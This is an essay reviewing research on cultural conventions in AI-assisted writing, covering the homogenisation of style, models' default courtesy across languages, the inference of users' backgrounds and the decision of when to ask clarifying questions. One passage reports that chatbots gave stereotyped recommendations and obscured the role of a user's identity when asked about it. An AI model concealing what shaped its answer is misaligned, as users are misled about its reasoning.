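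Agarwal and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. They also trained a classifier to guess a writer's country. With suggestions, its accuracy on the leave e-mails fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always answering "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Errors flagged by a grammar checker did not drop more among the Indians than among the Americans, so corrected English doesn't explain the change.

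*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that some similarity scores of this kind mostly track text length. Cutting the same Reddit comments to different lengths changed one score by eight times as much as the supposed cultural shift reported in an earlier study. Text length probably doesn't explain the result here, because the four groups wrote texts of similar length and the classifier is a separate test. Precision is a greater concern, because the significance test for the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, though they came from only 118 people.

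The evidence for the direction claimed in the title is weaker than the evidence that the texts became more alike. Suggestions brought the Indians' texts closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' texts closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Part of that difference may be because the Indians accepted more suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues argue that heavier reliance is itself a cultural difference and that adjusting for it would hide the harm. That is a fair reason to report the total effect, but the total doesn't show how much comes from Western content and how much from the texts containing more of the same model's writing. The Americans' texts also became more like one another.

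The researchers also did not measure directness. They warn that suggestions may push e-mail towards an informal tone that offends superiors, but the most common suggestions for the leave request included "finds you well". In the Japanese and American experiment, "I hope this email finds you well" counts as a high-context marker. The same phrase could therefore make an Indian writer's e-mail look more American in one study and more high-context in the other.

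### How models write by default

The 54 drafts that Sakai and colleagues generated also give a rough comparison of models, in markers per 100 words:

| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

All three models wrote more courteously in response to Japanese prompts. The choice of model mattered about as much as the language. An American using Claude would get slightly more markers on average than a Japanese employee using GPT-5.5. Each figure is an average of only nine drafts, so small differences mean little.

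Asking a model in English to write in a Japanese or Korean manner is a poor substitute for asking it in Japanese or Korean. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) put 600 questions about personal and workplace problems to eight models. They compared answers written in 12 other languages and then translated into English with answers written in English by a model playing a "native speaker" of each language. The role-played answers used more friendly words but were generally more direct, less formal and less attentive to the other person's feelings.

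One question was about a boyfriend who always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". Writing in Korean, GPT-5.5 had the user say they hoped he wouldn't take the feedback as an attack. Writing in English as a Korean, it had the user demand that he take responsibility. The English personas also favoured confrontation more often when the models had to choose an action. Some of the difference in tone may come from translating only one set of answers, and Won and Hu stress that they didn't check either version against real speakers.

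The largest body of evidence about real use comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026). The company sampled 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages and had Claude label which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, the models' replies expressed. The researchers reduced these labels to four scales and controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

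In Arabic, Claude leaned most strongly towards warmth. It was also more deferential than in English, kept closer to the user's request, and dwelt less on its own uncertainty. In English, it leaned towards caution, rigour, depth and candour. Hindi was close to Arabic on warmth, and Russian was close to English on rigour, which includes challenging assumptions and asking for evidence. Anthropic points out that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask Claude to assess the same business plan could form different opinions of it.

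The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values, and warmth in this study means things like politeness, humour and praise. The study measured how Claude talks to its users, and Claude may write differently to a third person on their behalf. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences, though it suspects the uneven amount and kind of training text in each language. It is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable, since an Arabic speaker may welcome the warmth or may be getting less candid advice.

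Models are often described as American, which is a simplification. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a survey of workplace and social values and compared the answers with those of six countries. When the prompt named no country, five of the models were closest to the United States, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six. These models are now older, and survey answers are weak evidence of how a model writes letters, since it could give American answers on job security and still write an apology in a very Japanese style.

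### Whether drafts erode ways of writing

Agarwal and colleagues call their findings a form of cultural imperialism. On this view, writers accept wording that isn't theirs from a few models that millions of people use. Their readers get used to it, and the text helps train later models, which makes the common style harder to avoid.

The experiments support the first step, for a single sitting. Published writing also shows some evidence of change. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of authors' native languages in academic abstracts have weakened since language models came into use. They weakened further when the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts, though the study treats that result as an upper bound because few scholars would have a whole abstract rewritten. The step about readers is still a conjecture. Sakai and colleagues say they measured the style of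 individual e-mails, not changes in people's underlying norms.

Sakai and colleagues accept that norms always change, but argue that AI differs from ordinary contact between people because it acts on a large scale and in a consistently biased direction. However, all three models in their study wrote differently for Japanese and English prompts, which makes a single direction doubtful. Japanese employees who use drafts in Japanese might come to sound more like one another, by adopting a model's version of Japanese courtesy, while still sounding unlike Americans. A comparison of national averages would miss this loss of variety within Japan.

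The other reply is that writers choose which drafts to use. More than a third of the Americans in the e-mail experiment didn't use both drafts. Among those who did, 63% found the mismatched draft at least as natural as the matched one, as did 42% of the Japanese. People may also like how models write. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), raters preferred polite replies written by models over those written by people, although the models used different strategies.

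A choice means less if people don't notice what they are giving up. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing tool after learning about its values, which suggests that some of their earlier reliance was unthinking. Writers may also notice the loss and continue anyway. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI for essays reported a significant loss of their own voice.

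Even informed choices can add up to a result that few people want. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ideas from an AI model improved individual stories but made them more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this kind of conflict mathematically. Each writer chooses how far to move from a personal style (0) to the AI's style (1). A writer gains *b* from being close to a standard that readers find easy, loses *c* from writing unlike themselves, and gains θ from standing out from others.

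When all writers have the same weights and each departs from the standard in a different way, the best choice for an individual is to move (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*) of the way to the AI's style. The best choice for the group replaces θ with 2θ, because one person's distinct style also helps everyone else to stand out. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, individuals move two-thirds of the way, when half would be best for the group. Stopping at half would preserve 2.25 times as much variety, measured by squared distance. If θ is 0, both fractions are three-quarters, so the best choice for individuals is also best for the group.

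The argument therefore depends on whether people value distinct styles. Thejaswi and colleagues say that convergence can be efficient when people don't. They chose their model's form for convenience and did not estimate its weights from real writers. In their simulations, tools adapted to each writer preserved more variety, about three times as much when each tool learned only from its own user as when every tool learned from everyone.

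Differences in how people write can be useful to a boss reading their e-mails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a boss thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee regrets a late request. If 80% of those who regret it apologise at length and 20% of the others do, a long apology raises the boss's estimate to 80%. If a drafting tool puts the same apology into 90% of the e-mails from both groups, the estimate stays at 50%. The tool saves each employee some effort, but those who are sorry have to find another way to show it.

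## Deciding which convention applies and when to ask

Suppose a program reading a manager's e-mail finds a colleague's reply, "It is possible." The program should estimate a 5% chance that the report will be late if the colleague writes directly, 72% if the colleague writes indirectly, and 36% if the two styles are equally likely. It can't tell from the words alone which figure is right, so it has to guess the colleague's convention from other evidence, rely on someone to state it, or ask.

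### Evidence about the speaker's convention

The language of a message is the easiest evidence to use, and models already respond to it. Tenzer and colleagues cite research in which a model's output followed the culture of the prompt's language. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) lists similar findings on political and moral questions. But many countries can share a language, and multilingual people choose a language to suit the listener, the topic and the occasion, as *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) points out. An engineer in Osaka who writes to a client in English probably does so for the client's sake, and may still decline requests in the Japanese way.

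When a prompt names someone's country, the model doesn't have to guess where they are from, but it still has to use that information. In the test of Persian taarof, naming Iran barely changed the larger models' replies.

Cultural cues, such as a name, a shop or the format of a telephone number, suggest a country without stating it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that cues pointing to the same group don't all affect models in the same way. A name alone can trigger a stereotype. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced the nationalities in a bias test with typical names, and the models made fewer stereotyped errors but still made some.

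A system cannot tell from a country or a cue whether the colleague is writing to a friend or to a boss who dislikes bad news. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) treat style as the joint product of situation, relationship and culture. They found that leading models had trouble adapting to all three in conversation.

The person's earlier messages are the most specific evidence. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which compares ways of signalling a user's identity to a model, describes conversation history as the most realistic, since a model has some history in every conversation after the first turn. History, unlike a name, can also show what the person did. In the earlier calculation, knowing a colleague's nationality raised the chance of a late report from 36% to 43%, while remembering one time the same phrase preceded a late report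 raised it to 66%.

### Measurement units as a test case

A model's guess about a convention is hard to score when nobody knows for certain what the speaker meant. Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing units of measurement, which have checkable answers. In one of their conversations, a customer sends a support chatbot a photo of a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, gives a name and a phone number, and asks for the temperature. The answer should be in Celsius if the customer is Zhang Wei and the number is 138-1234-5678, but in Fahrenheit if the customer is James and the number is (302) 555-0182.

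The dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 such conversations in English, built from 172 images. They cover Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 3,672 of them, the user asks about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. In the rest, the user asks for a time of day or a quantity in words. Each conversation comes in several versions, from a bare question to one in which the user says "I am from China."

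Miao and colleagues asked seven models from the Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families where a user was from, and separately had them answer the user's question. With one cue about the user's country, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. When answering the question, they chose the correct unit 30% to 60% of the time with no cues and improved much more slowly as cues were added, although the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. These scores are low, since always answering in metric units, or in dollars for prices, would have been right about 74% of the time, based on the number of conversations for each country.

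The models did much better when the prompt told them to infer the user's background before answering. Their scores for choosing the unit then matched or exceeded their scores for naming the country. Reasoning without that instruction helped less. The instruction also helped small models less, which often failed to connect the two steps. The largest Gemma model explicitly used the inferred country to choose the unit in 93% of its reasoning traces, and the smallest did so in 3%.

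### From units to refusals

A model can choose a unit of measurement by looking up the one used in the user's country. It can't look up refusals the same way, because two colleagues in the same Tokyo office may mean different things by "It is possible," and either may mean something different when saying it to a client.

The part of CAPRI without fixed answers is a closer parallel. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to label ten clock faces, from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., as morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night. Adding one cultural cue changed an answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so which country the cue pointed to hardly mattered. When asked how many eggs were in a basket, the same model answered "some" by default, "half" to a user called Lucas who mentioned samba, and "some" again to a user who said "I am from Brazil." If models treat refusals the same way, any hint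 that a user is foreign might make them suspect a hidden "no", whatever the user's country.

Some evidence suggests that naming the intention before answering helps with indirect remarks. Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 prompts, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", which implies a request for guidance. Five models, including GPT-4o, replied with and without a short definition of the kind of intention behind the prompt (seeking information, seeking direction or expressing a feeling). The 84 participants rated the replies written with the definition as more relevant and better overall. But the researchers supplied the right category, so the models didn't have to infer it, and the study didn't compare cultures. The models were also old or small by 2026 standards.

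### Building Hall's dimension into a model

CALM, by Shen and colleagues, goes beyond prompting by adding small specialist networks to Qwen3-32B. It first separates each text into its task, its explicit cultural concepts, such as honorifics and idioms, and its implicit signals, such as tone and indirectness. Three groups of specialist networks then process the cultural concepts and signals. One group, called Contextuality, is based on Hall's distinction, another on Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, and the third on research into national values. CALM combines their output into a representation of the cultural setting, writes itself a cultural instruction, and answers. If the answer doesn't seem to match the setting, CALM revises it once.

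None of the four main tests of CALM measures whether it can work out what an indirect speaker meant. When judging whether statements about cultures are true, CALM scored 89.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 93.1 for GPT-4. It did better than GPT-4 at recognising hate speech as people in five English-speaking countries would judge it (83.7% compared with 78.2%), and better than the other systems compared at detecting stereotypes and classifying values.

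Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. When they put the specialists in one undivided pool, the score on cultural statements fell to 82.9, about the same as with no specialists (83.5), so dividing them into groups seems to matter. But they never removed Contextuality alone or tried a different division, so it is unclear whether Hall's idea contributed anything. They warn that fixed dimensions may oversimplify cultures and encourage generalisations about "collectivist" or "hierarchical" behaviour.

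### Whether to adapt to an inferred culture

The main argument for adapting is that a program still applies a convention even when it doesn't try to guess the right one. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites research in which even models built for Arabic favoured Western names and things in Arab settings. In CAPRI, Gemini gave every price in dollars when it had no cue. A guess based on culture should on average work better than an unexamined default if the cultural generalisation is roughly true.

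Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that telling a model about a person's background can make its answers more accurate on average but less individual. They used data from 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Seven models answered 55 of its questions, once with no information and once with each person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. Five of the models matched people's real answers better with the profile, and GPT-5.1's average correlation with those answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. If two people were picked at random from a group, the first would be closer than the second about 50% of the time.

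Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, which is partly unfair. With only six facts about a stranger, the best guess is near the middle of the group, even though real people are scattered around it. Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour is harder to defend, because its answers moved towards the group for 69% of people even though the profile made its answers less accurate. The study also measured values, which may be easier or harder to guess from a profile than how a person refuses.

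Users may not know that a system has made a guess about them. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether American users stated their identity or only hinted at it, and that the chatbots obscured the influence of identity when users asked about it.

Assigning one country to each person works badly for bicultural people. Most of the people who checked CAPRI's conversations lived in the United States or Britain but had spent at least five of the previous fifteen years in the country they represented. One of them might want Fahrenheit to set an oven in Ohio and Celsius to discuss the weather with a parent in France. The British in general also mix systems, using miles on road signs and metres for shorter distances, so Miao and colleagues left British distances and room sizes out of the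 test.

The situation can also matter as much as nationality. In the 2003 questionnaire, the gap between Americans' answers about work and their answers about life outside it was almost as large as the gap between Americans' and East Asians' answers about work. A program that can't tell whether an American's message concerns work is therefore missing about as much information as one that can't tell whether the writer of a work message is American.

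### Settings and memory

These objections weaken the case for treating an inferred culture as a fact about a person, but a program can use it as a starting estimate and replace it when better evidence appears. It can also tell the user about the guess, as Kantharuban and colleagues recommend. A summary that reads "This may be a polite refusal, which is common in Japanese business e-mail" lets the manager, who may have worked with the colleague for years, reject the suggestion.

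User settings work well for the user's own preferences, such as units or how directly the program should write. They help less with reading other people's messages, because the manager's settings don't describe how the colleague who wrote "It is possible" communicates. If the manager knows the colleague's convention, the easiest way to tell the program is with a note such as "Kenji tells me plainly when he's late".

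Zhong and colleagues offer some support for learning from the individual. When they replaced the profile with a conversation, the share of people whose answers GPT-5.1 pulled towards the group fell from 81% to 32%, and it fell for all the other models too. But GPT-5.1 did not predict people's answers more accurately. Its correlation with their real answers dropped to 0.54 after conversations about careers and 0.57 after conversations about investment, both slightly below its score with no information at all. This is unsurprising, since GPT-5 had invented the conversations from the same profiles, so they contained no real evidence about the individual. With 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested moved further from the group averages, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure whether the models became more accurate.

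The form of the memory also matters. When Zhong and colleagues added a stored summary of values to GPT-5.1's profile, the pull towards the group rose from 81% to 93%, though this summary also came from survey data that track the person's group. A program would probably do better to store what happened ("wrote 'It is possible' on 3 March, report arrived on 5 March") than a label such as "indirect communicator", which would again treat the person as a type, based on a few episodes. Either way, the manager's program would be keeping a record of how each colleague refuses, and colleagues might reasonably object.

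### What a question costs

When the program lacks such a history, it can ask. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists and statisticians worked out how to value information before making a decision, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces current work on AI agents back to that research. Paek and Horvitz applied the idea to dialogue systems in 2000, according to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026). The system estimates how likely each possible user intention is, then compares the expected results of acting and asking.

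Suppose, as an invented example, that wrongly assuming the report is ready does the manager 10 times as much harm as asking a question. Asking is then better when the chance of a late report is above 10%, because the average harm from assuming is greater than the harm from asking. A manager facing a 36% chance should ask, and one facing a 5% chance should not.

Now suppose a blunt question, "Will it be ready, yes or no?", embarrasses the colleague, which counts as a harm of 4. The threshold for asking rises to 40%, so 36% no longer justifies the question. The second manager is as uncertain about the report as the first, but stays silent because of the harm the question would do. That harm is likely to be greatest among people who say "It is possible" to avoid an open refusal, so a program may do the most harm by asking where it most needs to ask.

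The manager can also plan for a delay without asking anyone, for example by moving the client call. If doing so needlessly costs 3, the average costs are:

| Chance of a late report | Assume it's ready | Ask tactfully | Ask bluntly | Plan for a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2.85 |
| 36% | 3.6 | 1 | 4 | 1.92 |
| 72% | 7.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |

At 72%, the manager should plan for a delay, since a question would probably only confirm the delay. A tactful question is the best choice between 10% and 67%. The blunt question is never the best choice, because at any probability either assuming or planning has a loss below 4.

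These figures assume that the colleague answers truthfully. For unreliable answers, where every wrong decision is equally bad, *CAPTURE* (2026) recommends asking if the chance of being wrong without asking exceeds the loss from asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The proof requires errors to be equally likely in both directions. Face-saving replies break that condition because politeness may lead people to say "yes" when they mean "no", but gives them no reason to do the reverse. If half the colleagues who will be late dodge the question again, asking avoids only half the losses. If the manager chooses only between assuming and asking, the threshold then doubles to 20% for the tactful question and to 80% for the blunt one.

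Careful wording can make the question less awkward and an evasive answer less likely. "Would tomorrow morning be easier?" lets the colleague accept a delay without refusing anything. The program can also ask the manager, "Did anything come up about this report today?", without causing embarrassment. The manager may remember the announcement from finance that the program never heard.

Asking a question also uses attention that the user could give to something else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that depend on one person, where an agent that keeps searching for an answer leaves that person free to help with the other tasks. Timing also matters, because the manager can still rearrange the afternoon if asked at noon, but the same question is nearly useless at 4:55 p.m.

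*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do if they knew everything. Models often don't ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a question about an "operating loss carryforward" in a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019, where models tend to pick an interpretation and answer.

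### A system that asks one question

Zhong and Hachisuka (2026), in *PragAlign*, built a system that asks selectively when helping people reply to messages. They argue that knowing a culture isn't enough to tell whether a deadline is flexible or who else will see the message, so the system doesn't derive the right reply from a cultural label. One part of the system reads the request and labels each relevant fact as observed, inferred or unknown. Another decides whether to proceed or ask the user one question, and is meant to ask only if the answer could change the reply. A general-purpose model then writes the reply.

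Both parts were trained on pairs of invented situations. In each pair, one version gave every important fact, so the system should proceed, and the other left out one decisive fact, so it should ask. Without such pairs, a system could learn to ask whenever a request was long or about a certain topic.

A test of PragAlign reported in August 2026 used ten situations written in Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers ranked three replies to each: one from the model alone, one from the model with a general instruction to consider relationship, channel and tone, and one from PragAlign.

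| | Model alone | General instruction | PragAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Chinese raters, average rank (1 is best) | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Nine Chinese raters, ranked first | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Three Japanese raters, average rank | 1.87 | 2.17 | 1.97 |
| Three Japanese raters, ranked first | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The Chinese raters' preference for PragAlign was statistically significant. The test treats their 90 rankings as independent although nine people made them, but eight of the nine gave PragAlign the best average, so the result doesn't depend on one rater. The differences in the Japanese rankings were not significant. Japanese raters ranked PragAlign's replies first most often, but also ranked them last more than twice as often as those of the model alone. With three raters, this pattern could reflect a Japanese preference for briefer replies, the tastes of three people, or chance.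 The two groups chose the same winner in five of the ten situations.

When PragAlign asked a question, its reply also drew on the user's answer, which the other two versions never had, so one would expect a better reply. The raters saw only the finished replies and answered no questions themselves, so the study measured how much the questions improved the replies but not how much they burdened the user. Zhong and Hachisuka also don't report how often the system asked. Without these two measurements, a developer can't tell whether PragAlign's threshold for asking is closer to 10% or to 40%.
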